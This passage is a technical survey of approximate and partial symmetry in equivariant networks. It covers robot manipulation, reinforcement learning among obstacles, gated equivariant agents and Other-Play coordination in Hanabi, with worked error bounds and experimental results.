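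Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, call the first change an object transform and the second an image transform. The designer wants equivariance to the object transform, but building it in requires the viewing angle and a model of how the scene projects onto the image. The image transform only moves pixels, so it is much easier to build in. Wang and colleagues built in the image rotation and measured the results, although the conventional advice was to give up on symmetry when it didn't fit exactly.

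### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

The effect of a slightly wrong symmetry depends on where it sends the inputs that occur in the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has to name the colour of points on a circle, which are orange on the right half and blue on the left.

Equivariance is correct if every transformed input also occurs in the task and the right answer transforms as the network assumes. For example, equivariance to flipping the circle upside down is correct because each point lands on another point of the same colour.

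Equivariance is incorrect if a transformed input occurs but its right answer differs from the one the symmetry requires. For example, a half-turn might send every orange point to a blue one. A network that is invariant to half-turns must give both points the same colour, so it is wrong about one of them and can't do better than 50 percent accuracy.

Equivariance is extrinsic if the transformed inputs never occur. Doubling the size of the circle moves every point to where there are no data and no right answer, so invariance to doubling can't contradict any label. Rotating a picture from the tilted camera also produces an input that never occurs, so equivariance to that rotation is extrinsic too.

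Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* that one task can mix all three kinds of equivariance, so they define the kinds separately for each combination of an input and a transformation. For example, half-turn symmetry is correct for a 0, extrinsic for a 4 because an upside-down 4 is not a digit, and incorrect for a 6 because it becomes a 9. In a robot's surroundings, a symmetry can likewise hold on open floor and fail beside a wall.

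### The angle between three ducks

To compare the kinds, Wang and colleagues simulated a scene with three toy ducks of different colours. Each example is a pair of images in which all the ducks have turned together by a multiple of 45 degrees between the first image and the second. The network has to identify which of the eight possible turns it was. When the scene is viewed from directly above, the task is invariant to rotation, because turning both images by the same amount doesn't change the angle between them.

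They then altered the images or labels in seven ways to imitate conditions that break image symmetry in practice, such as camera angle, occlusion and background. Six of these alterations make the invariance extrinsic, and in all six an invariant network was more accurate than an ordinary convolutional network of about the same size. Its lead was greatest when there were few training examples. The built-in symmetry therefore reduced the number of examples needed to learn the intended feature, even though it did not exactly match the task's symmetry.

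Wang and colleagues also tried data augmentation, training the ordinary network on copies of each pair turned by all eight rotations while leaving the test pairs alone. This network did almost as well as the invariant one, even though the turned copies look like nothing in the test, so the benefit doesn't depend on a special architecture. Wang and colleagues suggest that extrinsic symmetry spreads the training data over more of the input space, which makes the right rule easier to find.

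The seventh corruption makes the symmetry incorrect. It reverses the label whenever the yellow duck is left of the orange duck in the first image, so a turn of 90 degrees is labeled −90 degrees. Turning both images can now change the right answer, because it can move the yellow duck from one side of the orange duck to the other.

An invariant network must give the same answer for all eight turned versions of a pair. The yellow duck is on the left in half of them, so half have the original label and half the reversed one. This makes no difference for turns of 0 and 180 degrees, which are their own reverses, and the network can get these right every time. For the other six turns, it can be right only half the time. If all eight turns are equally common, its accuracy can be at most

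$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625.$$

The invariant network's results matched this ceiling of 62.5 percent, and the ordinary network did better. Adding turned copies to the ordinary network's training data made the network perform worse, because many of the copies had the wrong label.

### An arm that learns by trial and error

Controlling an arm is much harder than naming an angle, so Wang and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. Their simulated arm had to pull, push and pick up blocks, open a drawer and put a block in a bowl. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and it started with 20 to 100 recorded expert attempts at each task. A fixed camera viewed the workspace at an angle.

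The equivariant agent used a group of eight transformations made up of quarter turns and reflections. When the image turns or flips, the arm's horizontal movements must do the same, while its vertical movement and the opening of the gripper stay the same. This agent outperformed the four alternatives Wang and colleagues tried on all five tasks. One alternative combined an ordinary image encoder with an equivariant output stage, which suggests that symmetry in the image-processing layers matters. The agent still did worse than in Wang and colleagues' earlier experiments, where a view from above made the equivariance correct.

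Wang and colleagues tested how far the camera can tilt before the symmetry stops being useful by lowering the viewing angle from 90 degrees (straight down) to 15. The equivariant agent got worse, especially between 30 and 15 degrees, while the ordinary agent mostly stayed the same. This is geometrically plausible because lengths pointing away from the camera shrink to half at 30 degrees and to about a quarter at 15. The ordinary agent improved at pulling and pushing, perhaps because a lower view makes the gripper's height easier to judge.

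A final experiment made the symmetry incorrect without changing the agent. At every step, the simulator flipped the image left to right with probability one half, and then upside down with probability one half. The blocks didn't move, so the right action was the same for all four versions of the image. The equivariant agent had to flip its action along with the image, and it barely learned anything. The ordinary agent still learned a useful policy, presumably by recognizing from the rest of the picture when the image had been flipped.

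Flipped images had been harmless as long as they never occurred. A change in the inputs alone can therefore turn a symmetry from extrinsic to incorrect, so a designer can't assume that a symmetry that did well in training will stay harmless in use.

### The least error that a false symmetry causes

The calculation for the ducks assumes that all the inputs in an orbit are equally likely. The 2023 theory of Wang and colleagues removes this assumption. An invariant classifier gives one label to a whole orbit, so the best it can do is to choose the label with the most probability behind it. It then gets every other input in the orbit wrong. When the inputs are discrete, the error is at least

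$$\sum_{\text{orbits } O}\ \min_{y}\ \sum_{x \in O,\ f(x) \neq y} p(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the right label for input $x$ and $p(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. No better general bound is possible, because a flexible enough invariant network can reach this one.

The paper's smallest example has four inputs and a transformation that swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The first two inputs occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 and have different labels. An invariant classifier must give both the same label, so it does best when it uses the second input's label and misclassifies the first. The other two inputs don't conflict, so the least possible error is 0.3, however much data there are and however large the network is.

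The bound is low when the exceptions are rare, but that is not always reassuring. If a symmetry fails for only 1 percent of inputs, the classifier can be 99 percent accurate and still be wrong on all of them.

For numerical outputs, the best constant answer on an orbit is the mean of the right answers, and the error is their variance. An invariant network therefore has an expected squared error of at least

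$$\sum_{\text{orbits } O} p(O)\,\mathrm{Var}_O(f),$$

where $p(O)$ is the probability of the orbit. For an equivariant network whose output rotates or flips, one first undoes the transformation of each answer and then takes the variance. Suppose an arm must always push a block 5 centimetres to the left, and that every scene is as common as its mirror image. A flip-equivariant network has to push in opposite directions in the two scenes. Undoing the flip gives answers of −5 and 5, whose mean is 0, so the network with the smallest squared error doesn't push at all.

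The same calculation may explain why the agent with randomly flipped images barely learned. The four versions of each image were equally likely and required the same horizontal movement. After the flips are undone, these movements average to zero in both horizontal directions. This is only an analogy, because the theory covers squared error rather than reward, but an arm that is no more likely to move one way than another would get very little reward.

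Wang and colleagues also checked the classification bound on a simulated arm trained on two tasks with 400 demonstrations. The first task, stacking a triangle on a cube, is unaffected by swapping left and right. The second is pushing two objects to opposite sides, with a fixed side for each. A flip-equivariant network can't do this reliably because it can't distinguish left from right. If a fraction $c$ of the attempts are stacking, the network can succeed at most $0.5 + 0.5c$ of the time. Its measured success rates closely followed this bound, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

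The bounds also help find false symmetries that a designer has overlooked. On handwritten digits, a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections classified 91.8 percent of the 2s correctly, compared with 98.6 percent for an ordinary network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reflection, which can turn a handwritten 2 into something like a 5. But computing a bound in advance requires knowing how often each input occurs and which label it has, and for a new task the designer may have only rough guesses.

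### When extrinsic equivariance does harm

The 2023 paper shows that a purely extrinsic symmetry is not always worth trying, although the duck experiments might suggest that it is. The error bounds are zero for such a symmetry because they count only contradictions. The paper's first example uses four points in space. Two points labelled + lie above opposite corners of a square, and two labelled − lie the same distance below the other two corners. A horizontal plane separates the two classes, so the task is easy for a linear classifier.

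Requiring invariance to swapping up and down contradicts none of the labels, because no point is the mirror image of another, which makes the symmetry extrinsic. But a linear classifier with this invariance can't use height at all. Without height, the four points are the corners of a square with alternating labels. No straight line can separate those labels, so the classifier gets at most three of the four points right.

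A flexible network can still solve such cases, but the solution may be harder to learn. Wang and colleagues tested this with two interlocking spirals at different heights. An ordinary network only needed to find the plane between them, whereas a network invariant to height had to trace the boundary between the spirals. When they mixed these data with data for which the invariance was correct, the invariant network did worse as the share of spiral data grew.

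They found the same effect in a robot task. The arm again had to push two objects to opposite sides, but now the two sides of the workspace had different shades of grey. Of ten shades numbered from dark to light, the left side always had an odd-numbered one and the right side an even-numbered one, so a mirrored image never occurred. The ordinary network succeeded 99.5 percent of the time and the flip-equivariant one only 71.5 percent. The ordinary network could use an object's position in the image directly, while the equivariant one first had to learn which shades belonged to which side.

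Extrinsic symmetry seems to have helped with the ducks because it stopped the network from responding to how the pair of images was turned as a whole, which doesn't affect the angle between them. In the pushing task, it removed the distinction between left and right, which the answer depends on. The 2023 paper leaves open how to predict in general whether extrinsic symmetry will help or hurt.

The symmetry here left the network dependent on a proxy, the shade of the workspace, rather than the intended feature, its side. The same happens in the two-feature example when the designer lists only flips of the intended feature. On a workspace painted a single colour, the symmetry would become incorrect and the success rate could be at most 50 percent. If someone swapped the two sets of shades, a network that had learned them perfectly would push every object to the wrong side. The ordinary network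 could also have used the shades, but it had an easier alternative.

### Learning from a few dozen demonstrations

Most recent work on real robots tries to remove the mismatch between the image and the scene. Much of it uses imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce actions that people have demonstrated. A common method, Diffusion Policy, starts with a random sequence of actions and repeatedly removes noise until a usable movement remains. In *Equivariant Diffusion Policy*, Wang, Hart and colleagues built rotational symmetry into this process and reported an average success rate 21.9 percent higher than Diffusion Policy's on 12 simulated tasks.

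A camera on the robot's wrist creates a different mismatch. If the table, the objects and the arm all turn together, the camera's image stays the same, but the arm's movements must turn too. *3D Equivariant Visuomotor Policy Learning via Spherical Projection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by using the gripper's orientation, which the robot already measures. The network projects image features onto a sphere and rotates the sphere by that orientation. The features then turn with the scene in three dimensions, so the designer doesn't need an overhead view or several cameras.

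They compared this network with ordinary Diffusion Policy on a real arm, with 20 trials of each task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a pipe from a box of similar colour | 65 | 80% | 10% |
| Taking apart a U-shaped pipe | 65 | 85% | 65% |
| Taking apart a three-dimensional pipe | 65 | 75% | 15% |
| Retrieving objects from a grocery bag | 60 | 95% | 75% |

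The differences on the first and third tasks are too large to be luck. On the other two, the equivariant network succeeded in only four more trials out of 20, which could easily be chance. But it also did better on average across 12 simulated tasks, with 65.2 percent after 100 demonstrations, compared with 53.6 percent for the best ordinary alternative. With 200 demonstrations, the figures were 75.0 and 64.1 percent. The equivariant network therefore did about as well with 100 demonstrations as the best alternative did with 200.

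All the methods in this comparison also used data augmentation that rotated the gripper's recorded poses and actions, but this did not close the gap as it had with the ducks. One reason may be that the augmentation left the camera images unchanged. Its restriction to rotations in the plane of the table doesn't explain the gap, because an equivariant network limited to the same rotations did almost as well as the fully three-dimensional one.

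In a test more relevant to proxies, Hu and colleagues changed the lighting, cluttered the table and waved objects in front of the camera while the arm was removing the pipe from its box. The version limited to rotations in the plane of the table succeeded in 75 to 85 percent of these trials, about the same as the three-dimensional version's 80 percent without disturbances. This is good evidence that the policy is robust, but not that symmetry made it so, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary policy under the same disturbances. Rotational symmetry doesn't directly stop a policy from relying on lighting or background colour.

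Designers can also get much of the symmetry from how they describe the robot's actions. *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a wrist camera and expresses each planned position relative to where the gripper is now. If everything in the room moves together, neither the image nor the relative movement changes, so an ordinary network can give the same output. The researchers also give the network the gripper's position in the room because it is useful, which makes the symmetry only approximate.

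In simulation with 100 demonstrations, relative movements raised the average success rate from 40.8 to 46.7 percent. Expressing each movement relative to the previous step has the same symmetry in theory, but lowered the rate to 37.9 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that such a sequence contains less information about the overall path, which could make the task harder to learn even with the right symmetry.

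Other groups change the image or its mathematical description. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) replaces the perspective view with an orthographic projection, in which distant objects don't look smaller. Its agent learned surgical grasping in simulation, then succeeded in 70 percent of 20 attempts on a real robot, compared with 15 percent for the earlier method. In *RAVEN*, Klee, Hu and colleagues treat an image as a collection of light rays. Unlike pixels, rays have definite positions and directions in space, so they transform exactly when the scene moves. *MirrorDuo* (2026) pairs each demonstration with its mirror image and adds techniques to handle mild violations of reflection symmetry in real images.

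Pretraining can provide some of the same benefit without any symmetry. In the practical guide's simulations, Wang and colleagues compared image encoders trained only on the demonstrations with encoders pretrained on a large collection of photographs. All used relative movements.

| Image encoder | Average success with 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.7% |
| Equivariant | 55.8% |
| Pretrained | 57.3% |
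| Pretrained and symmetrized | 61.4% |

Pretraining alone helped slightly more than equivariance alone. Symmetrizing the pretrained encoder over eight rotations still added about four points, less than half of what equivariance added without pretraining. The symmetrized version also took roughly twice as much computing time to train as the original Diffusion Policy.

The gain can be smaller still when the original model is already very good. *Eq.Bot* (2026) adds symmetry to existing robot policies by first turning each scene to a standard pose. One version improved an older policy called CLIPORT by 7.95 points with 100 demonstrations, and raised its score on a rope-alignment task from 62.4 to 91.5 percent. On a different set of simulated tasks, the same version raised the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a large pretrained model that controls robots from images and written instructions, only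 from 96.5 to 97.0 percent. That removed one failure in seven, but this symmetry could not fix most of the remaining failures.

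## Robots among obstacles, where symmetry holds only in places

A wheeled robot crossing an empty square room to its charger can use the same rule in every direction. If the robot and the charger both turn by 90 degrees around the middle of the room, the robot's movement only has to turn by 90 degrees too. A pillar off to one side breaks this symmetry. It doesn't turn with the robot and the charger, so a movement that was safe in one part of the room may hit the pillar once turned.

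The tilted camera made the symmetry slightly wrong for every image, whereas here it is exact on most of the floor and wrong only beside the pillar. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that such exceptions can cause errors far from the pillar, and proposes switching the symmetry off only where it fails.

### When a decision problem is symmetric

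Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. It tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

The process is symmetric under a group if, for every transformation $g$,

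$$R(gs, ga) = R(s,a), \qquad P(gs' \mid gs, ga) = P(s' \mid s,a).$$

Turning the state and the action together must leave the reward unchanged and turn the outcome by the same amount. Under this condition, *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the best achievable values are invariant and the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions, is equivariant. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) claims only that at least one optimal policy is equivariant. If a pillar stands exactly between the robot and the charger, passing it on the left and on the right are equally good, so a robot that always passes on the left is optimal without being mirror-equivariant. Even the weaker claim has an exception here, because the scene is its own mirror image and a mirror-equivariant network without randomness would have to drive straight at the pillar.

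In *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020), van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues built such symmetries into agents that balanced a pole on a cart, crossed a grid and played Pong, and these agents learned faster than ordinary ones. In *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues proved that symmetry lowers the bounds on how many interactions an agent needs to learn an optimal policy, provided the symmetry holds.

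### How an error beside a pillar spreads

The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Many agents learn these values through one-step backups, which set the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

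Suppose the room is a grid, the reward is 1 for reaching the charger and $-0.01$ for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.99. A cell next to the charger has a value of 1. The cell before it has a value of $-0.01 + 0.99 \times 1 = 0.98$, and the one before that 0.96. Each value is calculated from that of the next cell on the way to the charger, so an error in one cell's value carries back to the cells before it.

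If the charger is two cells to the robot's right, with the pillar in between, the way around takes four steps, so the robot's cell is worth 0.941. But the network receives only the positions of the robot and the charger. If it is equivariant to quarter turns, it must give matching values to this situation and its three rotated versions, where the way is clear. Chang and colleagues represent this limitation by averaging the rewards and transitions over the group, so the blocked move succeeds three times out of four in the averaged model.

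Pushing straight ahead then has a value of 0.973, more than the detour. An agent that planned with this model would push against the pillar forever, and the true value of doing so is −1. The cell one step further back gets a value of 0.954 instead of 0.921, even though the move from there works normally. In the three clear situations, the values are slightly too low because the model gives each move a one-in-four chance of failing.

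Chang and colleagues give a general bound on such errors. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the difference between the true and averaged rewards for a state and action, and $\epsilon_P$ the difference between the true and averaged probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, one backup is wrong by at most

$$\delta = \epsilon_R + 2\gamma V_{\max}\,\epsilon_P,$$

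and no optimal action value in the averaged model differs from the true one by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max \delta.$$

With a reward mismatch of 0.1, accurate transitions and a discount of 0.99, the bound on the value error is 10. The error reaches 10 only if the agent meets the mismatch at every step, which gives $0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + \dots = 10$. If the agent meets it only once, 50 steps from now, the error in the current value is about 0.06.

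For transitions, the bound is too loose to predict anything. At the pillar, $\epsilon_P$ is 0.75 and $V_{\max}$ is 100, which gives a bound of 14,850. But no two values can differ by more than 200, and the errors calculated above are a few hundredths. The bound also depends only on the worst mismatch, so it is the same for one pillar as for fifty. It explains how a local error can spread, but experiments are needed to establish whether this matters in practice.

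### Loosening the symmetry everywhere

Before Chang and colleagues, researchers mostly dealt with imperfect symmetry by relaxing it throughout the network. Finzi and colleagues' residual pathway priors do this by penalizing the unrestricted part of each layer. On simulated walking and swimming robots, networks with these priors mostly learned faster than ordinary ones, but only when both the policy and the value estimates used them. On a humanoid, training became unstable.

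They also trained networks to predict a robot's next state and ran the predictions forward 100 steps. The relaxed symmetry lowered the relative error from 3.9 to 2.75 percent for the swimmer but raised it from 16 to 20 percent for Ant, a four-legged robot. Favoring a symmetry that may not hold can therefore make predictions worse, even when the network is free to depart from it.

*Approximate Equivariance in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the symmetry differently. Each layer combines several equivariant filters, using weights that can differ between the transformations of the group. The layer is exactly equivariant if these weights are all equal, but training can make them differ. Park and colleagues tested this on standard image-based control tasks, and on versions in which they tilted gravity, or repeated or reversed the agent's actions in certain regions.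 The table gives the total reward per episode for the best policy of each kind.

| Task | Version | Relaxed | Exact | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | Original | 389 | 522 | 309 |
| | Tilted gravity | 471 | 382 | 358 |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) | Original | 876 | 881 | 881 |
| | Actions repeated in a region | 859 | 749 | 855 |
| Ball in cup | Original | 961 | 958 | 970 |
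| | Tilted gravity | 969 | 966 | 959 |
| Reacher (touching a target with a two-joint arm) | Original | 903 | 950 | 519 |
| | Actions reversed in a region | 757 | 707 | 243 |

The relaxed agent did best in all four altered versions, but its leads were small on Reacher and ball in cup, as was its lead over the ordinary agent on Cartpole. In the original version of Acrobot, the exactly equivariant agent scored well above the relaxed one, which seems to contradict Park and colleagues' conclusion that relaxing the symmetry does not hurt performance when the symmetry is exact. The relaxed agent's clearest advantage was robustness to noise. When they added noise to the test images of ball in cup with tilted gravity, it scored 888, while the exact agent scored 0 and the ordinary one about 2.

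*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes a penalty on the free part as adjustable but not without drawbacks. In its experiments, data augmentation brought an ordinary network's task error down to that of a symmetric one but never made it exactly equivariant. When the augmentation covered only some of the rotations, scaling up did not eliminate the difference between the networks in either task error or equivariance.

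For teams of agents, *Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Shi and colleagues) bounds the loss from using a symmetry that holds only partly. *PEnGUiN* (McClellan, Brothers and colleagues, 2025) learns how much to blend equivariant and ordinary updates.

*MIRROR* (2026) learns transformations from recordings of a robot's interactions, then averages the policy over 16 of those transformations. This raised the average success rate on four tasks from 80.5 to 85.1 percent. Averaging over hand-designed symmetries gave a lower success rate than no averaging.

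### A gate between two networks

Relaxing the symmetry everywhere to handle the pillar gives up some of its benefit on the open floor. Chang and colleagues instead train a strictly equivariant network, an ordinary network, and a gate that selects between them for each state and action.

To find where the symmetry fails, the agent stores its past transitions and uses them to train two predictors of the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. On open floor, both can learn the true outcome. Beside the pillar, the unconstrained predictor can learn that the robot will stay where it is, but the equivariant one can at best average this place with the three clear ones, which gives the robot a three-in-four chance of moving. The predictors then disagree by 0.75 beside the pillar and by 0.25 at each clear place, on the same scale as $\epsilon_P$. For robots that move continuously, the method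 uses the squared difference between the two predicted movements. If the symmetry may also fail in the rewards, the predictors forecast those too.

The method labels the symmetry as broken wherever the disagreement is unusually large, which in the simpler grids meant more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The gate is a small network that learns to predict these labels. It outputs the probability that the symmetry is broken, and the method samples a yes or no from that probability each time. It uses the ordinary network's value if the sample is yes and the equivariant network's value otherwise.

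Agents with continuous actions also have a separate policy network, which needs its own gate. This gate depends only on the state and tends to open if the symmetry appears broken for any of a few sampled actions. The training signal from the rewards never reaches either gate, so a gate can't learn to open merely because the ordinary network's value estimates are higher.

If $\lambda$ is the gate's output, with 1 selecting the ordinary network, the bound on the value error becomes

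$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max\,(1-\lambda)\,\delta.$$

The bound falls to zero if the gate opens wherever $\delta$ is above zero, but does not change if the gate misses the single worst place. Strictly, the gate should open in all four versions of the pillar situation, because the averaged model is wrong in each. In practice, opening it only at the pillar may be enough, because the equivariant value network then trains only on the three clear situations, which agree about whether the move works.

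### Grids, walking robots and arms

Chang and colleagues first tested the method on a 15-by-15 grid with up to 40 fixed obstacles, using the same rewards and discount as in the example above. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps and repeated each run with five random seeds. They compared the gated agent with an ordinary one, a strictly equivariant one and two with relaxed symmetry, and plotted the returns as curves.

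Without obstacles, the gate stayed almost closed and the gated agent matched the strictly equivariant one. As obstacles were added, the strictly equivariant agent's performance fell fastest, the relaxed agents did only slightly better than the ordinary one, and the gated agent did best. The gated agent also did best when the robot could drive through half of the obstacles for a penalty of 0.5, which breaks the symmetry of the rewards. In another version, with 40 obstacles, 35 percent of moves went in an unintended direction. The strictly equivariant agent recovered somewhat, perhaps because a robot pushing against an obstacle would eventually slip past it, but the gated agent still did best.

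The results on simulated robots are more mixed.

| Task | Training steps | Best final return | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000,000 | Ordinary, slightly ahead of gated | Gated learned fastest |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 1,000,000 | Gated, by a clear margin | Gated also learned fastest |
| Swimmer, where the symmetry is nearly exact | 1,000,000 | Strict and one of the relaxed agents | Gated slightly lower |
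| Fetch, an arm reaching for a point | 30,000 | Gated, strict and one of the relaxed agents, about equal | |
| UR5e, an arm reaching for a point at a given angle | 500,000 | Gated | Strict and one of the relaxed agents became unstable or collapsed |

The UR5e result shows most clearly that a strict symmetry can ruin training. A real arm's joints turn only so far, and in some poses, such as fully stretched out, the arm can't move its hand in every direction. Videos accompanying *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* show the gate opening near these limits. On Ant, the gate opened when ground contact, friction or joint limits disturbed the symmetry.

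Part of the gain may come simply from having two networks. When Chang and colleagues replaced the learned gate with a constant half-and-half mixture of the two, the agent did just as well on Fetch and eventually reached reasonably good performance on Ant, though its learning was noisy. A gate that mixed them in varying proportions, instead of switching between them, failed completely on Fetch.

The right threshold also differed between tasks. Labeling only the largest disagreements as broken helped on Ant, while labeling a large share of cases as broken worked better on Fetch, so the designer needs a rough idea of how common the exceptions are. The method also takes more computing time. Where something like gravity breaks the symmetry nearly everywhere, the gate mostly selects the ordinary network and the agent gains little.

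### Left and right in legged robots

A legged robot's left and right sides are nearly mirror images, so mirror symmetry is a natural symmetry to build in. Some earlier designs did this by controlling half of the robot and having the other half repeat the movements. *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024) notes that such copying doesn't suit tasks like handling objects or climbing, where the two sides have to do different things. The robot only needs to respond to a mirrored situation with the mirrored action. *SWAP* (2026) builds this into a parkour robot, with an equivariant policy and an invariant value estimate.

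*Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) compared policies with built-in mirror symmetry (equivariant policies), policies trained on mirrored data and ordinary policies on four tasks for robots walking on two legs. The equivariant policies walked more steadily than the ordinary ones and treated the two sides of the task more evenly. The policies trained on mirrored data coped better than the equivariant ones with slight differences between the robot's two sides, probably because training on mirrored data makes the symmetry only approximate, as *Beyond Topology* (2025) notes.

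The most useful evidence about proxies came from the same comparison, in which equivariant policies trained on only one of two mirror-image versions of a task could also do the other. If a robot practises only on doors with the handle on the left, the proxy of always reaching left works as well in training as reaching for the handle. But a mirror-equivariant policy has to reach right when the scene is mirrored, so it can't learn to always reach left.

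### Proxies behind an open gate

A gate can let such proxies back in. Suppose the charger stood against the north wall throughout training, so that driving north usually brought the robot closer to it. On open floor, equivariance to quarter turns rules out a policy of always driving north. Beside the pillar, the gate selects the ordinary network, which can learn that policy. If someone moves the charger to the south wall, the robot may drive toward it across the open floor but turn north whenever it comes near the pillar. The ordinary network also learns mostly from the few places where the gate selects it, so it has fewer examples that could correct the mistake.

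Nobody has yet shown how often this happens. Chang and colleagues tested their agents in the same environments they trained them in, and never moved a goal away from a proxy. The gate offers some protection, because missing data alone should not open it. If the robot has only ever seen the charger in the north, both predictors can fit what it has seen, and the symmetry stays in force. This resembles Mouli and Ribeiro's rule for digits, applied to each place separately. The protection is weaker in the grids with 30 and 40 obstacles, where the method labels a fixed share of the examples in each batch as broken, however little the predictors disagree.

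In the grid, a designer could avoid the problem by including the obstacles in the network's input. If the obstacles turn with the robot and the charger, the symmetry is exact again and needs no gate. This doesn't work for joint limits, which are fixed to the robot's body and don't turn with the target. The designer could supply gravity's direction as an input, but gravity never points sideways in training, so the symmetry would become extrinsic.

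A designer can also measure the exceptions to the symmetry. *Where Does the Symmetry Break?* (2026) studies a policy that inserts parts into holes and was trained without regard to symmetry. It measures how much each property of the arm and its load reduces the policy's performance when the hole is tilted. A designer could use such measurements to tell which exceptions need an unrestricted network and which they can correct in the arm's controller.

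The gate can learn about an exception only from experience. In the grid, its training began only after the predictors had settled for 20,000 steps, or 40,000 with the most obstacles, and the robot had to run into each obstacle before the predictors could disagree about it. These collisions are harmless in a simulation, but in a real building the robot would drive into a cabinet added after training, because the gate would not open for it.

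## Players of Hanabi that cannot invent private conventions

An agent can pick up a proxy from its partner as well as from its surroundings, as the robot that always drives north did. This can happen when an agent learns a cooperative game through self-play, which means playing with copies of itself. Self-play rewards any signal that both copies interpret the same way, however arbitrary it is. Two copies might learn to use a hint about red cards to mean "throw away your first card". This convention helps them score well together, but a partner that trained separately will probably have learned a different one. A high self-play score is therefore a proxy for the intended objective, which is to cooperate well with a new partner.

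Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named this objective zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Several designers can agree on a training method but not on the strategies it produces. Each trains an agent separately, and the agents then play together without practice. The usual measure is cross-play, the average score when agents from separate training runs play together.

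### Ten levers

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. A self-play agent settles on one of the 1-point levers, because that scores the most with a copy of itself. Two separately trained agents then match only one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11.

The nine 1-point levers differ only in their labels, so any permutation of them is a symmetry of the game. A symmetric agent has to pull each of the nine with the same probability. If it pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$, two such agents can expect

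$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

This is 0.11 at $q = 0$ and peaks at 0.9 at $q = 1$. Symmetry stops the agents from settling on a particular 1-point lever, which leaves the 0.9 lever as their best choice. It doesn't force them to use that lever, since pulling one of the other nine at random is also symmetric. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, symmetric agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners they hadn't trained with. Self-play agents earned 1.0 in training, so a designer who compared training scores would have wrongly picked them over the symmetric agents.

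### Recolouring the cards

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the players try to build a stack of each colour in order of rank. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank. Hints are limited, and discarding a card restores one. The players lose one of their three lives if someone plays a card out of order, and losing all three ends the game with a score of zero. Otherwise the score is the number of cards in the stacks, at most 25.

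Hanabi's rules treat all five colours alike, so permuting them in any of the 120 possible ways leaves the game unchanged. Permuting the colours changes an equivariant agent's colour hints in the same way, but doesn't change which cards it plays or discards. This rules out a code in which a red hint means one thing and a blue hint another. Hu and colleagues found such codes in self-play agents. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another training run took this as an instruction to play the second card.

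Their method, Other-Play, imposes the symmetry through training. It looks for the strategy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\; J(\pi_1, g\pi_2),$$

where $J$ is the expected score, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and $g$ is a random permutation of the colours. In practice, each player sees every game through its own random recolouring. One player's red may be the other's green, so a private meaning for red fails in training just as it would with a stranger. The recolourings have to differ between the players. If both saw the same one, they would still agree on which cards were red, and the code would work as well as ever. Ordinary data augmentation, which would recolour the whole game at once, therefore wouldn't discourage it.

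Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score at about 24. But giving the agents an extra task, predicting whether each of their cards was playable, raised cross-play to 17.65 without any symmetry. The extra task therefore also made private codes less attractive, and was more effective than symmetry. Combining the two raised cross-play to 22.07.

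Twenty members of a board game club also played with the best agent from the combined method. They averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with an earlier self-play agent. Other-Play wasn't the only difference between the two agents, so this test doesn't show how much the symmetry contributed.

### Averaging over colours

Other-Play leaves the agent to learn the symmetry without guaranteeing that it will. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) introduced the equivariant coordinator, which guarantees the symmetry by symmetrizing its network over recoloured versions of the game so far. It also averages the network's memories of earlier turns across these versions.

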